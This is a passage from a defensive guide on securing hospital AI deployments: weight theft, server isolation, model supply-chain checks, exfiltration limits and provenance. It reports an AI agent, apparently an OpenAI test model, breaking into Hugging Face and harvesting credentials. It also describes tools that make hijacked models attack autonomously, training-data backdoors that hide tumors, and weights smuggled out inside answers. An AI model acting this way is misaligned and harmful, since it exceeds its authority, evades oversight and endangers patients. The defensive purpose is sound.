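The equipment for TEE.fail costs no more than the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur, but the attack also requires knowledge of hardware, operating systems and cryptography. A gang with a budget of $1 million could hire someone with that knowledge, then bribe a technician to let them in. Confidential computing is one of RAND's SL4 measures, but it is not enough on its own to bring a hospital to SL4.

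Confidential computing is still worth having, because most thieves would come over the network. Suppose each of 50 hospitals has a 0.3 percent chance of theft a year, with 0.25 percentage points from remote break-ins and 0.05 from people with physical access to the server. If confidential computing stops nine in ten of the remote thefts and none of the physical ones, the chance at each hospital falls to 0.075 percent. The yearly chance of theft from at least one hospital falls from 14 percent to about 4 percent.

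Two-thirds of the remaining risk would then come from physical theft. The split between remote and physical theft is a guess, but it suggests that a supplier that has already paid for confidential computing should spend its next dollar on physical security such as locks.

### Locks, seals and limits on keys

The cheapest useful measure is to lock the server in a rack and keep the key from its administrators. The TEE.fail attack requires both access to the hardware and control of the operating system. If the facilities manager keeps the rack key and the IT staff keep the passwords, an insider needs an accomplice to carry it out. At a small hospital this costs little more than the lock, although someone has to be available with the key when a part fails at night.

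A camera facing the rack also helps if somebody reviews the recording after an unexplained shutdown. An attacker normally has to switch off a server to fit something between the processor and its memory, so such a shutdown is also a good reason to open the case and look. Restarting the server produces a new request for the model key, which the supplier can see if it runs the key server.

To recognize tampering, staff need to know what the server's memory slots originally looked like. The first photograph should come from the manufacturer, because someone could tamper with the server during delivery. When the server arrives, staff can compare the slots with that photograph, take their own, and put numbered seals on the case. After each repair, someone other than the technician should compare the slots with the photographs and apply a new seal. Seals don't prevent theft, and a skilled thief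 may be able to replace one, but they make an insider more likely to be caught.

Nertney and Mandakolathur also mention vetted technicians and a separate management network, which is easy to overlook. Servers usually contain a small extra computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely, even when the operating system is off. NVIDIA's GPUs block this computer's access to users' data, but an intruder who reached it could still take over much of the server. The hospital should keep the small computer off the network that staff and medical devices use.

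The supplier can also limit which machines receive a key. Chuang and colleagues describe lists of approved processors, which some blockchain projects are now introducing. Such a list stops a thief who extracts an attestation key from a secondhand server and pretends to be a hospital, but not someone who attacks the hospital's own server, which is on the list. The same projects are also introducing checks that a machine is in a secure data center. These checks suit a university that rents space in such a center better than a hospital that keeps its server in a storeroom.

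Short-lived keys offer limited protection because a thief needs to obtain the key only once, and its later expiry does not protect weights already copied. But if each approval covers a single restart, the supplier can compare the number of keys released with the number of restarts the hospital recorded. An extra release would suggest that someone had forged an attestation. Short approvals also reduce how long a stolen attestation key remains useful, provided the supplier removes the affected processor from its list.

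### Encrypting, splitting and scrambling the weights

Some researchers try to protect weights by changing the file or how the model is stored in memory. These methods need less special hardware, and vendors may present them to hospitals as alternatives to confidential computing.

The most useful addition for a small holder is probably an encrypted file format. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common format for model files. It encrypts each block of weights with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file's table of contents stays readable so that existing software can still locate the weights, and a digital signature reveals any change to it. The file also contains rules about who may receive the master key, and a separate key service can enforce them.

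The overhead comes mainly when the software loads the model. Loading a 32-billion-weight model with the popular PyTorch library took 95 seconds instead of 1.6 and needed three times as much memory, about 195 gigabytes. With another library, NumPy, loading took a little over twice as long as usual. When the researchers timed a single block, decryption accounted for only about 14 percent of the loading time and copying data for most of the rest, so better software could probably reduce the delay.

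CryptoTensors provides only encryption at rest, so it protects the weights if someone steals a disk or backup, but not from someone who controls the running server. It is still worth using for the adapter that drafts discharge letters, since the backup company holds a copy. The format can encrypt selected blocks, so the hospital could encrypt only the parts it trained on its own records. The hospital must store the master key somewhere other than the backup.

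LoREnc makes a copied model useless by removing a small but essential part. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, split each large table of weights W into two:

W = W̃ + L

L contains the few strongest patterns in the table, usually four in the tests, and W̃ contains the rest. The supplier distributes W̃ and hides L in an adapter, part of which serves as a key and stays in a trusted execution environment. Authorized users get the original quality, with less than 1 percent extra computing in tests on an image model. Without the key, the language model GPT-2 kept repeating the same word.

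A thief can partly repair the damage with more training. When L was removed from the image generator Stable Diffusion, a score for how well pictures match their descriptions fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Training the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues emphasize that this is still well below the original, but a thief might find it good enough. LoREnc also does not protect against leaked keys or physical side channels. It was designed for phones, where full encryption is often impractical, and a hospital with a modern server has better options.

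Software for running models normally places the weights in long, orderly stretches of GPU memory, which helps a thief who has copied the raw memory reassemble the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged but loads the layers in random order and spreads them across memory in small pieces. It also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

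In tests of CloakLM, an attacker could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an ordinary model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method failed to rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Scattering the weights took up to three seconds and did not measurably slow the model's answers. But the attacker in the test only tried different orders for the pieces. A thief who stole a fine-tuned version of a public model could probably match many pieces to the public original.

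CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system and administrators are trustworthy, because anyone who controls the system can look up where each piece is. It therefore can't protect against the hospital's own IT staff. It might be useful inside a confidential virtual machine, which would hide the map of the pieces from them, while the scattering would hinder someone probing the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues describe the two techniques as complementary, but they tested on L40S cards, which have no confidential mode.

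### Hardware that never releases the weights

A more ambitious idea is to build a device that runs a model but cannot output its weights. Banks already protect encryption keys this way, with hardware security modules that sign a message without revealing the key. A secure weight module would hold the model, accept a question and return only the answer. It would erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

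For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Wider use of confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Some of the study's researchers work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers. The ranking mainly reflects the needs of the most advanced developers, not hospitals.

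Such a module is appealing because answers are tiny compared with weights. A model that writes 25 tokens a second produces roughly 100 bytes of text in that time. Even if a thief could make every byte carry part of the weights, getting 180 gigabytes out would take about 57 years. If the module served 100 conversations at once, this would fall to about seven months, so it would also need a limit on its total output. Such a limit would not stop a thief from using the model's answers to train a similar model, which is known as distillation.

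Building one is much harder than building a module for keys. The GPU reads the model's weights again for every token, so the sealed case would have to contain the GPU and all its memory while still letting heat out. Technicians couldn't replace a failed part without erasing the weights. Gekker and colleagues list the module as something the field should develop, so a hospital can't plan on buying one. The sealed Gemini server is probably the closest product on the market, since its seller says tampering shuts it down. But it still relies on confidential computing to keep the weights secret while the model runs.

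## Running an open-weight model on an isolated server

A hospital that runs a public open-weight model needs to stop patients' text from leaving the server and make sure that nobody has altered the model, but it doesn't need hardware that hides the weights from its own administrators. The main method is network isolation, which means setting up the network so that the server can't open connections to the outside. University Hospital Bonn has published a detailed account of such a system, along with the software, which other hospitals can download.

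### How the Bonn server is isolated

The Bonn service runs on one server in the hospital's data center. The server has eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. For its pilot, the hospital used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model would need 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 available, so the team used a more compressed version.

The programs run in containers. A container is a closed-off environment that gives a program only the files and network connections an administrator has listed for it. Nowak and colleagues divide the connections between containers into three zones:

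- The entrance zone has a proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on. It accepts connections only from the hospital's own network.
- The internal zone has the chat page and the model. It has no route to any other network, so a program there can't reach the internet even if it tries.
- The exit zone is optional. It is for the few outgoing connections the hospital needs, such as checking a password against the central staff directory.

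The server's firewall enforces the same limits a second time. It is set to default-deny, so it blocks every connection except those on a list. The exception for logins covers one address and port on the hospital's network, and a dedicated proxy checks the directory server's certificate before connecting. An intruder who took over the chat page would find it hard to send patient data out through this exception. The firewall also helps when an administrator makes a mistake, such as attaching the model's container to the wrong network.

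Bonn's software includes automatic tests for all of this, which staff can repeat after every update. The tests try to reach public websites from inside the containers, compare the firewall's rules with the intended ones, and look for ports (numbered entry points for network traffic) that should be closed. While the service is running, a monitor keeps checking its isolation. If a forbidden outgoing connection becomes possible, the system shuts down containers even if nobody has used the connection.

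The automatic shutdown puts secrecy ahead of availability. A technician who changes the wrong firewall rule on a Saturday could leave the hospital without its chat service until Monday. Such an outage is acceptable for a tool that corrects the wording of reports, but a department that depends on the model for urgent work would need a fallback.

The containers, the firewall rules and the monitor are all on the same server, so someone with full control of it could switch off the protections. Bonn makes this harder by giving the containers few privileges and keeping passwords and keys in memory instead of on disk. A second firewall elsewhere on the hospital's network, with a different administrator password, would still block outgoing traffic if someone took over the server. Neither firewall stops a clinician from photographing the screen or an administrator from plugging in a portable drive.

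### Approvals and the one-week pilot

Five parts of the hospital had to agree before staff could enter patient data with the names left in. The board of directors approved the funding. The data protection officer wanted the 30-day limit on stored chats and a written assessment of where data would flow. The information security officer required a live audit and a separate document on the software and access controls. The works council insisted that using the service remain voluntary. After examining the hospital's duties under the EU AI Act, the compliance department required a training course, and nobody can log in without completing it.

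Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the system in their daily work for one week in July 2025. They could choose from ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as simplifying a report for a patient. Answers began after about three seconds and ran at about 25 tokens per second. The radiologists' median rating for the system's stability was 10 out of 10.

The model did better at reworking existing text than at drawing conclusions. Of the 16 radiologists who used it to write a report's conclusion from the findings, three saw at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm a patient if uncorrected. Translation scored highest for quality and had no reported errors, but only two people tried it. The server received 40 requests in the busiest hour, with at most two at the same time, so the pilot provides little evidence of how the server performs now that the service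 is open to the whole hospital.

The monitor detected no forbidden connections during the week, but this is weak evidence that the system would resist an attack. Even a server that intruders broke into twice a year on average would have no break-in in about 96 percent of weeks. The monitor also checks for openings to outside networks, so it probably wouldn't have detected someone misusing a valid login. Nowak and colleagues report the live audit but no test in which hired experts tried to break in.

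The automatic tests are better evidence than the quiet week, because they deliberately attempt what the system is supposed to prevent. The system passed all of them. But the tests cover only the routes the team thought of, and an attacker may think of others.

### Checking downloaded weights

Even an isolated server gets its model from outside, and the files may be harmful, so an administrator should first check where they come from. In May 2026, someone uploaded a fake OpenAI model to Hugging Face. It stole passwords from Windows computers. According to news reports collected by Toolradar, it was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours, though the attacker may have inflated the figure. The fake topped the site's popularity ranking, so a high ranking doesn't prove that a model is genuine. An administrator should follow the link on the developer's website instead of searching for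 the model by name.

The next step is to compare the file's fingerprint, or checksum, with the one the developer published. This offers little protection when the checksum and the file are on the same page, because an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. It is better to get the checksum from a separate source, such as the developer's own site or a colleague at another hospital who downloaded the model months earlier.

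A digital signature solves this problem more thoroughly, because producing one requires the developer's private key. Not every developer signs its models, though, and checking a signature requires the developer's genuine public key.

Some older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain code that runs when the file loads. A Safetensors file contains only the weights and a table of contents, so a hospital should choose that version when both exist. If a model is available only as a pickle file, a small site should pick another model.

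A file without any code can still exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes such a flaw in Ollama, a popular free program for running models. The flaw was in the part that loads GGUF, another common file format. An outsider could read parts of the server's memory, including other users' conversations, with three requests and no password. Ollama released a fix on February 25, 2026, ten weeks before the security company Cyera made the flaw public. A hospital that updated the program once a month would have installed the fix before the flaw became public.

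A model download also includes smaller files, such as the tokenizer, which converts text into the tokens a model works with. Toolradar's digest includes a report that attackers can alter a tokenizer file to hijack a model's answers and send data out, so the checksums have to cover every file in the folder. Some models also come with their own code, which the loading software will run if a setting called "trust remote code" is on. The sample configuration in Meta's *Self-hosted Llama deployments for regulated industries* turns this setting off and puts the software in offline mode, so it can't download anything by itself.

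Checking a model's source, file format, checksum and signature can't reveal what it learned in training. It could have learned a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose someone slipped examples into the training data that taught a model to leave tumors out of its summaries whenever a report contains a certain phrase. The developer, unaware of this, signs the finished file, and the hospital downloads a model that passes all of these checks but still has the backdoor. Testing it on a few hundred old reports probably wouldn't expose the backdoor, since the phrase may not occur in any of them.

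A hospital can limit the damage from a backdoor more easily than it can find one. Isolation prevents a manipulated model from sending records to an outside address. Having a doctor compare each summary with the original protects against omissions, whatever their cause. Where an omission would be dangerous, the hospital could also run a sample of reports through a second model from a different developer and review the differences between the summaries.

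### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in part of its systems, which raised the question of whether the models on the site were still genuine. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent carried out the whole attack. It got in through a malicious dataset that made the company's software run code, then collected login details for other internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the attack was the work of one of its own models, which it had been testing.

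Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. It released this statement the same week it detected the intrusion, and finding no evidence of changes does not show that the intruder couldn't have made any. The Record notes that OpenAI did not say how long the agent had access before Hugging Face noticed.

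A hospital that had recorded checksums before July didn't have to rely on the statement. It could download its model again, compare the checksums and know within an hour or so whether that model had changed.

### Servers left open to the internet

Servers that strangers can use without a password are a much more common problem than poisoned models. Ollama, for example, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on by default. Somebody who wants to share the model with colleagues has to change one setting, and if the computer can also be reached from the internet, that change lets anyone use the model.

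SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 addresses in 130 countries with an open Ollama server over 293 days. Fewer were open at any one time, since 36 percent of the addresses appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A more recent estimate by Cyera, cited by NewMaxx, is that roughly 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed in May 2026.

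Almost half of the servers that SentinelLABS found offered models that can use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. Tool use makes an exposed server much more dangerous. If a hospital's model can search an index of patient records, a stranger who reaches the model can ask it for a summary of a patient's history without breaking into a database.

Attackers quickly find servers left open to the internet. Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026) describes 14 decoy servers that a fraud-detection company put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or nearly 1,100 requests per decoy per day. Most visitors only gathered information, such as which models were installed, and only about 6 percent of the addresses asked a model to write anything.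 The company sells protection against such abuse, but other decoys also drew heavy traffic. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that one run by the security company GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

Some attackers now use the models they find to carry out further attacks. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an automated tool that looks for exposed models and uses them to plan break-ins. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the tool's operators mistook a Symantec decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. The instructions told the model to scan for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, continuing for up to 100,000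 steps without asking a human for approval.

Symantec's decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the finding doesn't show how well the tool works or how many real servers it has hijacked. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people or programs looking for models or trying stolen passwords. Zenity Labs found similar cases between March and May 2026, when it caught three separate operators using its decoys to run hacking software.

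Such a hijacking can harm a hospital even if nobody copies its weights or records. The hospital pays for the electricity, its staff wait longer for answers, and the attacks may appear to come from the hospital. The Bonn design guards against this by accepting connections only from inside the hospital and requiring a login. Kaspersky's *LLMjacking* recommends strict protection from the first day. Its advice includes access tokens that expire quickly and a limit on how much each user can request, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026). The request limit makes the model less useful to an intruder who has stolen an employee's password.

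### Protecting prompts and logs

Prompts can leak from a hospital's own server through faulty software or wrong settings, so Nowak and colleagues are right to disagree with Meta's claim, in its guide, that running a model in-house eliminates the risk of data leaks. Senges (2026), in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, gives an example from llama.cpp, the program that runs the model on Synacktiv's server. The program had a status page that showed users' prompts to anyone who could open it. Its developers have since made the page safer, but Synacktiv turned it off anyway. Synacktiv's proxy also forwards only requests on a short approved list, so a similar page in a future version would be inaccessible unless somebody added it to the list.

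Not saving chat history on the server is the safest option, and Synacktiv's first version keeps no conversations or documents. But many clinicians will want to return to a draft the next day. If the server does save chats, Bonn's 30 days is a reasonable upper limit for keeping them, including in backups.

Logs need a different approach because the hospital may need them long after the chats are gone. Meta recommends recording the time, the user, the department, the type of request, the model version and whether the request succeeded, but nothing from the patient's file. With those details, staff could see, for example, that one account sent 4,000 requests on a Sunday night. Meta also suggests software that finds and masks identifiers such as Social Security numbers before they reach a log. The software will miss some, and it can't detect when a rare illness identifies the only person in town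 who has it, so it is safer to keep prompt text out of the logs altogether.

The HIPAA rule on security documentation sets a retention period of six years, but Meta also tells hospitals that HIPAA requires them to keep audit logs for seven. State law or a contract may require longer retention, so a hospital should ask its lawyer before it sets a deletion date.

A log that names users can conflict with promises to staff, such as Bonn's agreement with its works council not to monitor employees. A hospital can keep a log for security under such an agreement if both sides settle in writing who may open it and why. A copy of the log should go to a second machine, where an intruder on the AI server can't erase it. This needs another narrow firewall exception, like the one for logins.

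### A procedure for a smaller site

A clinic can run an open-weight model on one GPU instead of eight. Synacktiv runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a single GPU that costs about €9,000, not counting the rest of the server. Four people can use it at once, each with up to 126,000 tokens of text. In a speed test it produced about 218 tokens per second, almost nine times the speed of the Bonn pilot, largely because the model is much smaller and fits on one GPU. Bonn's published software also includes settings for models that run on a single consumer GPU.

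Synacktiv's isolation is simpler than Bonn's but stricter in one respect. The model's container has no network connection and exchanges messages with the proxy through a special file on the same machine. The container can read the weights but not change them, so an intruder who took over the model program couldn't alter them. Senges accepts that a virtual machine would separate the programs more strongly, but found it slower and harder to maintain.

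A firm that runs several GPUs for different clients also has to choose between CUDA, Nvidia's standard software, and an alternative called Vulkan. CUDA needs a driver component that manages memory on all the cards in a machine, so a flaw in that component might let one client's program reach another's data. Vulkan doesn't need this component. In Synacktiv's tests, Vulkan was 2 to 9 percent slower than CUDA at processing prompts and practically as fast at generating answers.

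The table presents the Bonn and Synacktiv designs as a sequence of steps. The 300-bed hospital with four IT staff could manage the full version, perhaps with help from an outside firm. The last column is for a small practice with one part-time administrator and a few users.

| Step | Test | Minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on permitted uses, approvals and a deletion date for chats | Every office concerned has signed | One page signed by the director and whoever handles data protection |
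| 2. Download the model on another computer; check its source, format and checksums | Change one byte in a spare copy; the check must fail | The same |
| 3. Put the server on its own network and block all outgoing connections | Try to reach outside addresses from the server | No network cable and no Wi-Fi |
| 4. Run the model in a container without a network and with read-only weights | From inside, try to connect out and to overwrite a weights file | Standard software at its default setting, open only to the same computer |
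| 5. Let in only approved computers and types of request | Try from a ward computer, the guest Wi-Fi and a connection outside the building | Staff use the model at the machine itself |
| 6. Give each user an account, with a narrow exception for the staff directory | Try a departed employee's account; try another port on the directory server | Separate accounts on the machine, with no link to the directory |
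| 7. Limit stored chats; keep patient text out of the logs | Enter an invented patient; search the logs the next day, and the chats and backups after the deletion date | Save no chats |
| 8. Check the isolation automatically and shut down if it fails | With no patient data on the server, open the firewall on purpose; the model must stop | A weekly look at the cable and wireless settings |
| 9. Update every month, then repeat the tests and compare the checksums again | The dated results are on file | Bring updates on a clean drive; repeat steps 2 to 7 |

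Staff should use only invented text until the first eight steps have succeeded. The tests in steps 3 and 4 need a control, because a faulty test that always reports "blocked" would give the same result as a working firewall. The administrator can run the outgoing test once before blocking anything, to confirm that it detects an open connection. The test should use numeric addresses as well as hostnames, since a failed name lookup can hide an open route. It should also cover both IPv4 and IPv6, as Bonn's firewall rules do.

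The minimum version relies on an air gap, meaning the server has no network connection. Meta recommends a private network for most hospitals and reserves air gaps for places with the highest security needs, such as military medical centers, because they make every update laborious. For a single computer with a few users, it is reasonable to choose the air gap instead, because unplugging a cable takes no skill and a part-time administrator can easily get a firewall rule wrong. Harmful software would then get in mainly through the drives that carry updates, so the practice should use those drives for nothing else. The computer also needs an encrypted disk and a locked room, since a thief could carry it away.

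Setting up the minimum version would probably take a few days, and the monthly work perhaps half a day. SIIM, a society for imaging informatics, offers a hands-on session on running models behind a hospital firewall that requires no previous experience and includes a deployment checklist. An air-gapped computer can safely miss an update if its administrator goes on vacation for three weeks, but a server on the hospital's network can't, so somebody else has to know how to install updates or switch the server off.

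## Detecting a theft and responding to it

An isolated server can still leak weights if somebody changes a firewall rule or logs in with a stolen password, so the holder needs a way to detect a theft. Weights are easier to monitor than patient records. Records leave a hospital legitimately all day, in referrals, insurance claims and laboratory orders, and a single leaked page can harm someone. A model file is large, a thief needs nearly all of it, and staff seldom have a reason to send it anywhere once they have installed it.

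### How long the file takes to leave

The time a thief needs depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

DeepSeek-R1, the model in University Hospital Bonn's pilot, has 671 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 336 gigabytes. This model is public, so nobody needs to steal it, but a closed model could be as large. Copying out a file of that size would take about 45 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and about 31 days at 1 megabit per second.

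| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion weights, 4 bits each | 336 GB | 45 minutes | 3 days | 31 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per weight | 96 GB | 13 minutes | 21 hours | 9 days |
| 8 billion weights, 4 bits each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adapter | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 3 minutes | 27 minutes |

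A speed limit that delays the theft of the largest model by a month delays the theft of the adapter by less than half an hour. This is a problem for the 300-bed hospital because its adapter may reveal patients' details, whereas its large chat model is public.

Compression also helps the thief. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed models much more than anyone would for normal use, reasoning that a thief can repair the damage later with more training. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained on a billion tokens, scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5 percent. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, although the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. Nobody has shown that a model with 671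 billion weights would still perform well after such compression and retraining, so the nine days in the table are a cautious assumption for the defender.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

A holder can interrupt a theft only if the transfer takes longer than the holder needs to react. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts into three groups: those that finish before any human can intervene, those that take days or weeks, and those so slow that the model may be out of date by the end. An egress limit, a cap on the rate of traffic leaving a system, can move a theft from the first group to the second. The holder can calculate the cap by dividing the size of the weight file by the time it needs to respond.

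Suppose nobody at the hospital reads alerts for the 62 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. To keep the 336-gigabyte file from leaving over a weekend, the speed cap has to be below 12 megabits per second, or about 3.5 for the compressed copy. The adapter would need a cap of about 7 kilobits per second, and at that speed a chat page with 3 megabytes of code would take almost an hour to load. A speed cap therefore can't protect the adapter, so the hospital has to watch who opens the adapter file.

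The upload cap should cover everything the AI server sends, including traffic to other computers in the building, because a thief can move the weights to an office computer first and send them out from there. Brown and colleagues consider upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defenses, but a network limit doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive.

Watching the hospital's whole internet connection for large transfers works badly because legitimate transfers are also large. If the hospital sends 400 scans of 500 megabytes each to an outside radiology service every day, that is 200 gigabytes a day, and backups can be larger. Staff who get alarms every night soon stop reading them.

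Measuring the AI server's traffic separately is better, since a chat server mostly sends text. Brown and colleagues point out that servers that run models do one narrow job, so their normal traffic is predictable. The backup can run at a fixed hour to a fixed address, with an alarm if it goes elsewhere or suddenly grows. If the hospital keeps its large models on an offline disk and leaves them out of the monthly backup, no file of that size should leave the server.

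A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for instance through slightly unusual word choices. Brown and colleagues assume that each user receives ten pages of text a day, a tenth of which could carry hidden data. With 1,000 users, that comes to 3 megabytes a day. If the thief could collect everyone's answers, stealing the 336-gigabyte model would take about 300 years, but stealing the adapter would take only 67 days.

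Rinberg and colleagues propose catching thieves who hide weights in a model's answers by running the same questions again on a second, trusted server and flagging words the model was unlikely to choose. They estimate that this would slow the theft of a model with 30 billion weights at least 200-fold. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) extends the idea so that staff can check after every answer without the risk of false alarms adding up. Some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token still went unnoticed for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens. A hospital with one AI server has more urgent things to spend money on than a second server for these checks.

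### Signs that a small team can watch

Most of the useful signs are already in logs that the hospital's equipment can produce.

| Sign | Where to look | Common innocent cause | Can an outside service watch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual outgoing volume | Firewall or network switch | Backup, image transfer | Yes |
| An unexpected program opens a weights file | Server's audit log | Backup, checksum test | Yes, if the hospital turns on the log and lists the permitted programs |
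| New administrator account, or a login at an odd hour | Server and staff directory | New employee, vendor maintenance | Yes |
| Failed attestation, or a key release without a restart | Key server's log | Firmware update | Usually a job for the supplier |
| GPU busy at night, or far more requests than usual | GPU status program and request log | Scheduled training | Partly; the hospital has to define what is normal |

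Unusual reads of the weights file are probably the best sign of weight theft. The model program normally reads the file when it starts, so a different program reading it at 3 a.m. is suspicious. An alert for such reads works for a small adapter as well as for a huge model, and it can catch a copy to a portable drive. The hospital can also place a decoy file with a tempting name in the same folder. Once the backup and the checksum test are set to skip the decoy, nobody has a good reason to open it.

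GPU use is harder to interpret because it varies so much in normal operation. It can still reveal a stranger using the model, a contractor distilling it, or a thief compressing the weights on the server before sending them.

An intruder with full control of the server can turn off its logging, so the second machine that keeps copies of the logs should set off an alarm if they suddenly stop arriving.

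Outside monitoring companies are best at spotting suspicious accounts and logins, which look much the same at every customer. Many of these companies don't publish their prices. Assuming a service costs $10 to $25 per computer a month, covering 600 computers at the small hospital would cost $72,000 to $180,000 a year. Covering only the AI server and 19 computers that administrators use would cost at most $6,000 a year, though some companies have a higher minimum charge. The cheaper option wouldn't detect an intruder who starts on a ward computer until they reach the server. Either contract should state whether the company may disconnect a machine itself at night or only phone the hospital.

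### Proving that a model is a stolen copy

If a suspicious model turns up online, the supplier first has to establish where it came from. Matching checksums are enough to identify an unchanged file. If a thief has fine-tuned or compressed the model, its checksum will be different, so the supplier needs a mark that survives those changes.

A watermark is a hidden pattern the owner adds to the weights. Strictly speaking, a fingerprint is a feature the model already has, though many researchers also use the word for secret questions and answers that the owner trains into it. Neither prevents a theft, which is why Zhu and colleagues call watermarking passive.

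Watermarks are useful to a supplier with many customers because each copy of a model can carry a different one. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in a single layer of a model, long enough to record when and where the copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole code. That is a small amount of fine-tuning, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

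A watermark unique to each copy of a model can matter to the hospital as much as to the supplier. If 50 hospitals hold the same X-ray model and one copy leaks, its watermark would show which hospital it came from and clear the other 49. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) notes that miqu-1-70b, which an anonymous user published in 2024, turned out to be a closed model that its developer had shared privately with early users.

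Fingerprints have had much harder tests. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six fingerprinting methods on Llama 2 and on versions that other developers had trained further on 5 million to 700 billion tokens. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the researchers treated 0.5 or more as evidence of common origin. They also checked how often each method wrongly matched unrelated models.

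| Method | What it compares | Score after 5 million tokens | After 13 billion | After 700 billion | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0% |
| REEF | Internal signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| CREF | Internal signals | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98% |
| AttnDiff | Internal signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 71% |
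| TrFP | How signals change from layer to layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The three methods that compare internal signals survive fine-tuning, but at this threshold they match so many unrelated models that they are nearly useless as evidence. TrFP held up when the researchers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, as long as the owner kept the test questions secret. But TrFP is the researchers' own method, so it needs testing by others.

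All six methods need access to the suspicious model's weights. If a thief offers the model only through a website, the owner has to rely on its answers. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten methods that work from answers alone and found that a dishonest host could evade most of them while keeping the model useful. One simple trick is to suppress the model's most likely first words, which stops it from giving a memorized secret reply. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a newer method that identified marked models in all 57 tests, which included active attacks. But the researchers checked for false matches on only three unmarked models, too few to support an accusation in court.

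Even a close match between two models may not settle a dispute over copying. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) found that Huawei's Pangu model resembled the open model Qwen2.5-14B far more closely than other pairs of models resembled each other, but Huawei denied having built its model on another company's.

Fingerprints also would not show that a stolen adapter came from the hospital. They identify a model's ancestor, so they would match the stolen version to the public base model and to everyone else's versions of it. The hospital would need to watermark the adapter or include in its training letters a few invented patients, whose details a stolen copy might repeat.

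### The response, step by step

The hospital should decide in advance who may disconnect the server without asking for approval, because a thief can finish copying the weights in the time it takes to find a manager. The steps run roughly in this order, but a second person should start the last one as soon as the server goes offline.

1. **Isolate.** Disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on. Its memory may contain traces of the intruder's programs, which disappear when the power goes.
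2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the memory, disks and logs to a clean drive, and write down who handled it. Save the firewall's log early, since many firewalls overwrite old entries within days.
3. **Withdraw keys.** From a clean computer, change every password and access token that the server held. Ask whoever runs the key server to stop releasing the model key. Issuing a new key doesn't protect an encrypted file that the thief already has, because the old key still opens it, so someone also has to destroy the remaining copies of the old key.
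4. **Tell the supplier.** Do this the same day, even if the facts are unclear. The supplier can look for extra key releases and for the same intruder at other hospitals.
5. **Assess the exposed data.** List the files the intruder opened and compare their sizes with the volume that left. Allow for compression, which can shrink text to a quarter or less. If the logs can't rule out that a file left, assume that it did.
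6. **Notify authorities and patients.** Start with the shortest deadline, and correct the report later if necessary.
7. **Keep care running.** Switch to the manual procedures that staff have practiced. Before the model returns, reinstall it from the offline copy and compare checksums, since the intruder may have altered it.

### Notification deadlines

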